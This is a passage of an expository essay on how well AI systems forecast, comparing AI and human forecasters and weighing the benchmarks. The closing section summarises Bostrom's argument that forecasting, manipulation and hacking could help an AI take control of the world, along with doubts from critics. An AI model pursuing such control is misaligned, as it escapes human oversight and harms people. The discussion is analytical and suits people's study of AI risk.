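Specialists did barely better in their own fields than well-read outsiders. But knowledge of a country is different from intelligence, which Tetlock's next study measured directly. From 2011 to 2015, he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Mellers and colleagues (2015) analyzed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the volunteers on 199 questions over two years. They measured fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, with tests such as picking the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the pattern test correlated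 with accuracy at 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

So intelligence helped, but not very much, accounting for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between volunteers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The true relationship is probably stronger, because luck affects forecasting scores and people have good and bad days on intelligence tests, and this noise weakens the correlation. Correcting for it plausibly raises 0.23 to about 0.3. The volunteers were also more intelligent than the general public and varied less in intelligence, which weakens the correlation further.

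The way people worked mattered more. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.49 with how often a volunteer updated his forecasts, about 0.3 with how long he spent on them, about 0.2 with political knowledge and 0.1 with open-mindedness. These figures don't prove that updating makes people accurate, since keen forecasters may update more often and also work harder in other ways. The evidence is better for training and teamwork, because the organizers assigned people to them at random. About an hour of training in probability improved scores by roughly 10%, and people in teams did better than people working alone.

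Forecasting skill also lasted from year to year. Volunteers' accuracy in one year correlated with their accuracy in the next at about 0.65, and about 70% of each year's superforecasters, the top 2%, stayed in that group the next year. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead.

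Everyone was still less accurate when forecasting further ahead, as even a perfect forecaster would be. Suppose a candidate leads by three points, and the lead moves at random by about 0.3 points a day. The candidate's chance of winning is 98% with 25 days to go, 84% with 100 days and 69% with 400 days. A perfect forecaster's average Brier score therefore worsens from 0.02 to 0.13 to 0.21, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. The perfect forecaster's advantage shrinks from 0.23 at 25 days to 0.04 at 400 days.

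### How ForecastBench and FutureEval work

The Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, runs ForecastBench, where AI developers enter systems that forecast events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which the institute generates from records of subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For these, forecasters can see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due.

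The institute converts Brier scores into an index on which higher is better:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)$$

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain and always right scores 100. Harford reports that in the autumn of 2026, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning just over 61.

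Harford comments that ordinary people and models are much closer to the chimpanzee than to perfection, but a perfect score may be impossible. If every event had a true chance of 70%, the best possible forecaster would average a Brier score of 0.21 and get an index of 54. The gap between 68.9 and 100 therefore doesn't measure how much forecasters can still improve.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval, which compares AI systems, or bots, with people on the same questions at the same time. According to Metaculus, 173 bots in the spring 2026 tournament answered 297 questions on subjects from petrol prices to elections. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their past accuracy, also answered 99 of these. They had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that time and couldn't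 see the professionals' forecasts.

Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on the questions that the professionals did not get, so that a bot can't join the team by being lucky on the questions that count. It then combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}}\right)$$

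A score of zero is a tie, and a score of −20 means the bots gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did. For example, if the professionals said 50%, the bots said 41%.

Both tests use events that are still in the future. On past events, a model can do well without forecasting, by remembering what happened before its knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends) or by finding the answer on the web. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that most claims of AI matching the best human forecasters had relied on past events, and that nobody had reliably reproduced them in large live tests.

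### Whether better models forecast better

"ForecastBench" (2024) found that models with more general ability made smaller forecasting errors. The correlation was about −0.7, whether ability was measured by users' votes in blind comparisons or by the computing power used in training. This is far stronger than the 0.23 among the volunteers, but AI models also differ far more than the volunteers did. The institute later put the adjusted Brier score of GPT-4, from 2023, at 0.131 and that of GPT-4.5, from early 2025, at 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. In October 2025 it extended this trend and expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026.

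Newer models have later knowledge cutoffs as well as more ability, so some of the improvement may come from fresher information. A comparison within FutureEval avoids this problem. Metaculus runs 65 bots of its own with the same instructions but different models or settings. For eight models, it ran one bot at the standard setting and one that reasoned for longer. The bot that reasoned longer won all eight comparisons. If each were an independent coin toss, this would happen once in 256 times, but the comparisons aren't fully independent because the bots answered the same questions. With GPT-5.1, longer reasoning raised the average score from 4.6 to 11.3.

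Among the models, GPT-5.1 finished ahead of the newer GPT-5.2, and o3, from early 2025, came fourth, though the margins of error overlap. General ability clearly helps over several years of progress, but it doesn't reliably predict which of two models released a few months apart will forecast better.

Developers can also improve a model's forecasts with a scaffold, a program that guides the model through searches and drafts, and combines several of its attempts. Metaculus's *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, but says that it can't make a weak model match the best ones. Winning bots used an average of about 1.7 research sources, compared with 1.0 for the others. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus's own simple bots made the top ten.

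Much of this advantage seems to come from diligence. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, a bot from the forecasting company Preseen read official Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville is a skilled forecaster who works with Preseen, and a year earlier he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best people on political questions. He now thinks hard-to-explain judgment matters less than he had believed, because people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do. This fits Mellers and colleagues' finding that time and frequent updating predicted accuracy better than intelligence did. An AI system can easily put in the equivalent of many hours of work and update its forecasts often.

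AI may do worse on the questions a planner most needs to ask, which are about what will happen if he does one thing or another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. For example, a bad economy may lead voters to replace the government, and may then continue under the next one. A forecaster can therefore rightly expect a bad economy if the opposition wins without thinking that the opposition would cause it.

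The institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilizations, because nobody can rerun an election to see what the other party would have done. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on many times from the same point, then compare the results with the AI's forecasts.

### The gap closes

The bot team's scores against the professionals show how quickly AI has caught up:

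| Tournament | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead showed no sign of shrinking in the first year. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus calculated that if the teams were equally good, a lead that large would occur by chance about once in 100,000 times. By spring 2026, most of the lead had disappeared.

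*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a *p*-value of 0.935 for the summer gap. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that big 93.5% of the time. But the *p*-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction, so either team could still be somewhat better.

Nine of the ten individual professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten still did in the summer. The summer result is more impressive than it sounds, because among 274 bots a few are likely to be very lucky. Combining more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

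ForecastBench produced a similar result with a different method. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the difference between superforecasters and several AI systems was no longer statistically significant. The best system, from a company called Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It ranked just above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first AI system to do so. On an early ranking for dataset questions alone, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

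AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest open to both people and machines. A bot came eighth in the summer of 2025, the first to reach the top ten, and another came third in the spring of 2026. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning that summer's Cup, but AI systems took the top two places when it ended in September.

### Old baselines, copied prices and luck

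Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that AI systems have matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, but its objections are worth taking seriously. One objection is that the human scores date from July 2024, when a group of superforecasters answered the questions once, mostly alone and with little updating, although discussion and updating are a large part of what makes superforecasters good. The AI systems answered different questions up to two years later. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions but admits that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

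A forecaster's score on the index depends on the difficulty of all the questions in the pool. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts, because the pool had become harder.

Most of this objection does not apply to FutureEval. Its professionals forecast the same events as the bots, in the same weeks, and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. In July, Good Judgment itself praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark current, and cited Metaculus's finding that professionals had beaten the bots every quarter by a large margin. In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result.

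Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market, noting that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had been given. A system that repeats the price can look accurate, but its accuracy comes from the people who traded in the market. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the price in the question would score 70.9 on the market half of ForecastBench. In August 2026, three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than that. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still less than they would have scored by copying it exactly.

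Dominus also compared 527 forecasters with the market price on the day their forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price the forecasters had seen. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters seemed to do clearly better, and with so many comparisons, about two forecasters should seem clearly better by luck. Dominus thinks these two deserve more credit than this suggests, because other people had singled them out before he ran the test.

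Copying market prices can't account for Cassi's score of 76.6, since a system that copied the newest price would have scored only about 72.3. The superforecasters had the prices too, and some wrote that they had used them, so the comparison was fair in this respect. But both improved only slightly on those prices. Cassi's system beat the market's Brier score by 0.022, and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017.

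The *Financial Times* tested an AI forecasting system on the US central bank's interest rate decisions, and the system did only as well as the market. According to Good Judgment, the system reported relying heavily on market prices, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for instance, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut when the market put the chance just above 90%. The cut happened, but if its true chance was 92%, a forecaster who said 100% had a 92% chance of being right, so this example is weak evidence of skill.

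Luck matters most in the Metaculus Cup, which has only about fifty or sixty questions. If 30 contestants were equally good and half of them were bots, bots would take both top places about a quarter of the time. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were still there partway through the summer contest, and the bot that came third in the spring had fallen to fortieth. The Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) reports two more reservations from Ben Wilson, who runs the comparisons at Metaculus: most of the human contestants are amateurs, some of whom answer only a few questions, and the scoring rewards answering many questions, which is easier for a machine. The Cup shows that bots can now compete for first place, but the FutureEval scores are better evidence of how good they are.

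### A human ceiling or a line passing through

None of this contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. If people are already close to the limit of accuracy, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. But if the limit is much higher, AI will still be about as good as the best people for a period before surpassing them.

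In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Alexander proposed using this prediction as a test. He usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but he has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others and has never found a decisive refutation. If AI matches the best human forecasters and then levels off, he says, there may be something special about that level, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. If AI goes far beyond that level, he thinks we should worry that it will do the same in other skills. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

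How big a lead should we look for? Irreducible error is the same for everyone who answers a question, so it cancels out when we compare two forecasters' Brier scores. Only their own misses, squared, are left:

$$\text{AI's lead} = (\text{people's miss})^2 - (\text{AI's miss})^2$$

averaged over all the questions. AI's lead can therefore never be larger than the people's own squared miss. If the best people typically miss the true probability by ten percentage points, a perfect AI system would beat them by only 0.01. On ForecastBench's index, that would be a rise from 68.9 to about 70.6. Anyone expecting a superhuman forecaster to score 90 could look at that result and conclude that AI had hit a ceiling.

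By the same formula, if AI beat a team of professionals by 0.01 in 2027, the professionals' typical miss would be at least ten points, however accurate the AI was. A miss that large could reverse many decisions, so it would be hard to argue that people had been close to the limit.

Measuring such a lead takes many questions. For events with a 70% chance, it takes about 340 questions, as before, to distinguish a ten-point error from luck, and about 1,340 to distinguish a five-point error. FutureEval's professionals answer about a hundred questions per tournament, so a year of tournaments might reveal the larger lead but probably not the smaller one.

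AI would also have to outperform people on the right kind of question. Alexander guessed in July that bots were very slightly better than the best human forecasters on finance questions and very slightly worse on everything else. Predicting share prices better than people do would be little evidence of an advantage in predicting elections. Good Judgment complains that even ForecastBench's market questions include some that could be answered from a database, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. A fair test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim would compare AI with a team of trained people on geopolitical questions, after correcting the people's calibration.

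If AI won such a test only because it read a thousand documents while the people read twenty, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that it won through diligence more than judgment. But some of the error they attribute to randomness would still have come from people not using information that was available to them.

A plateau would be harder to interpret. AI systems learn from human writing, read the same news as human forecasters and often start from market prices, which are also human forecasts. This could keep their accuracy near the human level even if the true limit were much higher. Scores also flatten near a limit while skill keeps improving. If a system's typical miss halves every year, from 20 percentage points to 10, 5 and 2.5, its Brier score improves by 0.03 in the first year, 0.0075 in the second and about 0.002 in the third.

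The summer result weakly suggests that the bot team's progress is levelling off. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the team gained about two points a month on the professionals. At that pace it would have led by about seven points in the summer, but it was still just behind. All three scores are uncertain, so the shortfall could easily be luck, and the mid-2025 score may have been unusually bad.

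A plateau in 2027 would support Narayanan and Kapoor most strongly if AI models kept improving at other tasks while forecasting systems that used different sources and ignored market prices all stopped improving at about the same score. If only the systems that start from market prices stopped there, the more likely reason would be that they all relied on the same human forecasts.

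## Whether AI can forecast scientific and technical advances

AI systems now forecast elections, prices and other public events about as well as top professionals do, but forecasters have a lot of evidence to start from on those questions. If a company has beaten analysts' profit estimates in 15 of the last 20 quarters, for example, a forecaster can start at 75% and adjust for recent news. There is no such track record for a device unlike anything people have built. There is usually no market price to consult either, and there is no news coverage of an idea nobody has had yet.

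Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, had eight AI models forecast the answers to 287 yes-or-no questions as of July 1, 2026, with and without access to earlier news. Without it, the models scored between 50.3 and 55.0 on the index that ForecastBench uses, where always answering 50% scores 50. With a news archive and a screened web search, the best model reached 58.4, and the models that read the most pages tended to improve the most. On 54 questions that also had a price on the prediction market Polymarket, all eight models did worse than the market when they could not search, but six roughly matched it when they could.

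Web search helped the AI systems a lot on questions about technology. But Wang and colleagues explain that these questions were often about whether an announced event, such as the release of a new AI model, would happen as planned, so the best evidence could be a company's own web page. When the published forecasts were all wrong, as they were about one film's opening, the AI systems repeated the mistake. A system that worked this way in September 1933 would have found Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power in *The Times* and might have repeated it.

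AI systems have done well at predicting how people will respond to a new product. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested this on 30 technology projects that were raising money from the public on Kickstarter. AI models compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and predicted which would raise more. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking by money raised, so it put about 79% of the pairs in the right order. The human rankings, from 346 managers and three investors, had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45.

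With only 30 projects, the margin of error on 0.74 runs from about 0.5 to 0.87, and the best of many models probably had some luck. The AI advantage is probably still real, because several other models also scored above 0.60. But people have written about thousands of earlier Kickstarter campaigns, so this wasn't a data-poor case. And the models predicted how much money a pitch would attract, not whether the device would work.

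### A test on 4,760 advances

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested forecasts of science directly. Their test, CUSP, covers 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Most come from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and lists of prominent AI papers. An AI model turned the summaries of these papers into 17,429 questions of four types:

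- Will a method achieve this result by a certain date? (Some of these questions describe the real result and others an altered version, for which the correct answer is no.)
- Which of four mechanisms will make the advance possible?
- How would you solve this problem? (Another AI model grades the proposal out of 10.)
- In which month will the advance appear?

Six models answered. These are their results on advances from after each model's knowledge cutoff:

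| Model | Yes-or-no questions | Choice of mechanism | Median error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.1% | 79.2% | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 69.9% | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.0% | 58.9% | 10 months late |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 53.0% | 26 months late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.6% | 46.6% | 12 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | 45.3% | 43.4% | 4 months late |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | |

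GPT-5.4's own proposals averaged 5.04 out of 10. They scored 3.3 for "alignment", which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the proposals rarely matched the methods scientists went on to use. But their grading rules define alignment as whether a proposal addresses the stated problem, so this score is hard to interpret.

One of their examples concerns opioid drugs. Morphine and fentanyl relieve pain by acting on the mu opioid receptor, a protein on nerve cells, but they can dangerously slow breathing. The receptor works through a partner protein that binds and releases a small molecule called GTP. In December 2025, scientists reported compounds that promote the release of GTP more than its binding. In mice, barely effective doses of one such compound strengthened and prolonged the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart.

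When asked whether a method would show this by December 2025, GPT-5.4 answered no, because such exact findings are rare. The altered question asked whether a method would show the same preference for releasing GTP *without* stronger or longer pain relief. GPT-5.4 answered yes, because many people were working on related drugs. Both answers counted as wrong. For the mechanism, it chose compounds that activate the receptor only weakly, which had more evidence behind them at the time. It dated the advance to November 2029, almost four years too late. It proposed an elaborate program to measure the receptor's signals over time and use a statistical model of them to design compounds.

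GPT-5.4's first answer was reasonable, because scientists could make a huge number of equally specific findings and few of them will appear by any given month. The question concerned one that did appear because it was drawn from a paper that reported it. The "no" to the altered question may be wrong, since it means only that the paper's summary doesn't support the altered claim. Another laboratory might have found a compound that fits it.

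### What the scores measure

The models did not do much better on yes-or-no questions about advances they could have read about in training, as they should have if the questions tested foresight. GPT-5.4 scored about 50% on advances from before its knowledge cutoff, almost the same as on later ones.

Wu and colleagues also let GPT-5.4 search the whole web, including the papers that contained the answers. On 123 advances from after its cutoff, its score for dates rose from 0.24 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect, so it was evidently finding many of the papers. But its score on yes-or-no questions rose only from 53% to 55%. In one case it overlooked a size limit in the altered question. So these questions seem to measure attention to small changes in wording at least as much as foresight.

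Wu and colleagues add that the models did worse than always answering no, which would be right 57% of the time. That comparison seems unfair, because 57% is the share of all questions whose answer is no, while the models' scores weight real and altered results equally. Scored that way, always answering no would get 50%.

The late dates result partly from how the test selects events. Suppose 100 advances will arrive at an even rate over the next ten years. A forecaster who can't tell which will come early might reasonably date each of them five years ahead. After six months, only about five have arrived, and the forecaster's dates for those five are all at least four and a half years too late. The test leaves out the advances the forecaster dated too early, because they haven't happened yet. Llama 3.3 was also the best model at dates but the worst at choosing mechanisms, which is suspicious.

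A question about the future avoids this problem. In April 2026, the best AI system scored 79.6% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer. The models had to predict when a system would reach 83%. A system reached that score in May, earlier than any of the models predicted. This is better evidence that the models underestimate the speed of progress, but it is only one case.

GPT-5.4's 79.2% on mechanisms is more impressive. It scored less than four percentage points higher on advances from before the cutoff, so memory can't explain much of the result. But in a multiple-choice question, the model is given the idea and only has to judge whether it is promising. Popper's point about the wheel was that having the idea is most of the invention. Also, an AI model wrote the wrong options, which may have been less convincing than a method that scientists had actually used.

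People did better than GPT-4o when both had the same evidence, scoring 73% to its 52.5% on the yes-or-no questions and 67% to its 40% on mechanisms. This suggests that the yes-or-no questions contain information a careful reader can use. However, the comparison covered only 100 advances in AI, and the people answered after many of them had happened. They skipped any they thought they recognized, but they still knew roughly how AI had developed since October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, and even GPT-5.4 is now well behind the best. CUSP is therefore weak evidence about what the strongest models of late 2026 can foresee.

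### Predicting the results of experiments

An experiment is a better test of scientific foresight than a headline, because the question can describe exactly what the scientists will do without giving away what they will find. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, wrote 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen AI models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. (Many questions asked for a number or an explanation, so these scores are better than they look.)

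The experts were much better than the models at judging which of their own predictions to trust. Both rated how far each result could be predicted without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the results they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable, while the models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' ratings, but not the models', to choose some experiments to skip.

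Newer models can often rank experiments by their results in roughly the right order. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models up to eight hours, a powerful computer and access to the web. One task was to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction, which differed in a single ingredient, by how much product each would yield. On 100 tasks from published papers, the best system's rankings had an average correlation of 0.478 with the real order, which means it ordered roughly two in three pairs correctly. The correlation may be higher for ordinary experiments, because the researchers chose these tasks partly for their difficulty.

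Sixteen tasks used unpublished experiments, such as measurements of how strongly different antibodies bind to the coronavirus. Twelve of the thirteen systems (one model ran at two settings) did significantly better than chance. No model could have had access to these results, so this is some of the best evidence that AI can predict new findings.

However, GPT-6 Astra did no better at its highest thinking setting, which took almost five times as long. Tu and colleagues found that the systems relied on the same simple rules, in which the outcome rises or falls steadily with some property. The systems' rankings had a correlation of 0.52 with each other but only 0.33 with the measurements. Averaging many AI forecasts would leave much of the error in place because the systems tend to make the same mistakes.

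Training on past cases can make a language model much better at forecasting research results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict which of two AI research ideas would work better. GPT-4.1 was right about half the time. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool for finding related papers, it was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. When the researchers trained it on its own written reasoning instead, it did no better than before. The model trained on earlier pairs seems to have learned what kinds of ideas tend to work, which is closer to base-rate forecasting than to reasoning from mechanism.

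The trained system also beat human experts, getting 29 of 45 pairs right compared with 22 for the majority vote of five researchers, though that difference could be luck. On 35 unpublished ideas, which the system couldn't have read about, its accuracy was 63.6%. This result is encouraging, but the sample is too small to settle much.

Forecasting which ideas people will pursue is a different problem. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models the papers on a topic up to a certain date and having another model judge whether later papers matched their predictions. Qwen2.5 scored higher than GPT-4.1, but its predictions were also broader, which made them easier to match. Li and colleagues couldn't tell how much of its lead came from that breadth.

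An AI system that can run experiments doesn't need to foresee their results very well, as long as it chooses useful ones and learns from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight problems in AI research. Each model or expert designed experiments, and the same AI system carried them all out. The best expert on each problem needed about 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback, so the model's advantage might not carry over to experiments that take years.

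### When the answer leaks

Researchers can score forecasts of past events immediately, but even a small leak of the answers can ruin the test. A forecaster who says 60% for events with a true chance of 70% averages a Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better, while a perfect forecaster averages 0.21. If the first forecaster already knows the answer to one question in twenty, his average falls to 0.209 (0.95 × 0.22), slightly better than the perfect forecaster's.

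*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of later events. Later knowledge can also leak in before training begins, through the tokenizer, the program that divides text into the pieces of words a language model works with. According to *SciTBERT* (2026), a tokenizer built from text of all periods may treat a term as a compact unit because the term became common later, which gives a model of an earlier period a hint about the future.

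Web search can also reveal later information. An old article may have new headlines beside it, and a search engine may rank a page highly because of events after its publication. Wang and colleagues had an AI model examine each page without seeing the question or the answer, and it withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. They then had 3,087 pages checked again more carefully and found 14 that had passed but seemed to reveal later information. At that rate, a system that reads 20 pages has about a 9% chance of seeing at least one such page, though the information will often be irrelevant.

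They also ran the test with only an archive of pages saved before July 1, which can't leak in this way. The models still got about four-fifths of the improvement, so most of it didn't come from leaks. But the outcomes were visible when some of the questions were written, which could have influenced the choice of questions.

### Models that have read only old text

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model built to explore questions such as whether an AI that knew only the science of an earlier time could work out what came next. They trained the model, Talkie, on 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from English text published before 1931. They suggest testing whether models like it can arrive at later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines or the 1942 patent behind the photocopier.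 They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

So far, Levine and colleagues have measured what probability Talkie assigns to descriptions of later events. If a model gives a text a probability of one in eight, the text carries three bits of surprise, because 8 = 2³. The researchers calculated the surprise of short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events and divided each result by the description's length. Surprise per unit of length rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

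A language model's surprise at descriptions of later events is a poor measure of foresight, because a description can be surprising just for containing a new word, like "transistor". *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that for several models trained on text up to a cutoff date, surprise begins to rise shortly before the cutoff. A likely reason is that people go on writing about an event for years, so a model whose text ends in 1913 was trained on little text about 1912. Some of the rise after the cutoff may come from missing vocabulary and background rather than a failure to predict.

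Talkie has had one small success at programming, though its training text supposedly included nothing about digital computers. Given a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, it wrote some correct ones. When an example encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All of its correct programs were either very short or small changes to the examples.

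If Talkie failed to invent the helicopter, that would be weak evidence about stronger minds, because Talkie is a weak model by modern standards and scanning errors fill its old books with garbled words. In one experiment, models trained on raw scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on text that people had copied out. A success would be much stronger evidence, but only if no later text had leaked into the training data. Some did slip through the filter, and Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after World War II. The training data may also have included accounts of Hiroshima, which would undermine a test of whether Talkie could come up with Szilard's chain reaction. The wording of a question can also reveal too much. Asking whether a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, for example, gives away most of the discovery.

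### A treaty that nobody has signed

Political questions can also be very different from those on which a forecaster has a record. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system estimated 1% and Preseen's estimated 2.2%. Alexander was alarmed because his movement had put a lot of money and effort into pursuing such a treaty.

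He decided the question was probably too unlike those AI forecasters had been tested on, such as who will win the next election or whether two countries will go to war within a year. He also pointed out that AI experts had forecast the progress of AI better than superforecasters had. But he admitted that it looked bad to reject the AI forecasters the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his views.

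Alexander's reason for doubt is a good one, but it applies equally to answers he liked better. He had asked the same systems whether colds in the United States would become half as common by 2040. They gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, and he was impressed that they agreed. None of them has a track record on questions like that either, and forecasters who rely on the same evidence can agree and all be wrong. A lack of relevant experience also doesn't show whether a forecast is too high or too low, so Alexander would need another reason to think the treaty more likely than the systems' estimates.

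## How much power better foresight would give

Bostrom and Yudkowsky think an AI system would have much more power to achieve its goals if it learned to forecast new technologies, and people's reactions to them, far better than any human can. Others expect the world to be too unpredictable, or too slow to change, for better forecasts to matter that much.

### Choosing the path

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport, because he knows that is his friend's goal and trusts him to get there. For the same reason, he expects the chess champion Garry Kasparov to win even though he can't predict Kasparov's moves. If a superintelligence were as good at steering the world toward its goals as Kasparov is at winning chess games, people could not predict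 which technologies it would use, only that it would achieve its goals.

The friend can do this because he knows where the streets lead. A planner who could foresee technologies and reactions would have something like a street map of the future. Suppose a route has ten forks, and a wrong turn at any of them ends the trip. Someone who guesses will arrive on about one trip in 1,024. Someone who is right at each fork 90% of the time will arrive on 35% of trips, and someone who is right 99% of the time will arrive on 90% of them. So when a long plan allows no mistakes, slightly better judgment at each step greatly raises the chance of success.

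Bostrom's version of the argument is in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. Forecasting is part of strategizing, which Bostrom describes as the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. He thinks a system with only some of these abilities could use them to get the rest. For example, a system very good at AI research could build itself social skills. He had already predicted in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that superintelligence would lead to "explosive progress" in every field of science and technology.

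Bostrom counts a system's ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world, including everyone else's AI. A system that could outplan all of its opponents together would almost certainly be powerful, but it is unclear whether any system would ever get that far ahead.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading guide, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size made humans far more powerful than other apes. Davis replies that the much larger increase before that, from small animals to apes, had no such effect. An elephant's brain is about ten thousand times as heavy as a mouse's, yet elephants do not dominate the world. A superintelligence might likewise be far more intelligent than we are without being far more powerful.

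One reply is that even Stone Age people spread across almost the whole planet, which no other ape came close to, so something about human minds gave them an advantage early on. But most of humanity's power came later, from knowledge that people accumulated over thousands of years with much the same brains. An AI system wouldn't have to accumulate that knowledge again, because developers train it on much of what people have written. It would still have to outdo people who have the same written knowledge and their own AI systems.

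### Short tasks and long plans

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, accept that AI will surpass people at programming, hacking and at least parts of science. But they doubt it would have much advantage in planning years ahead, where chaos forces even the best forecaster to rely on rules of thumb.

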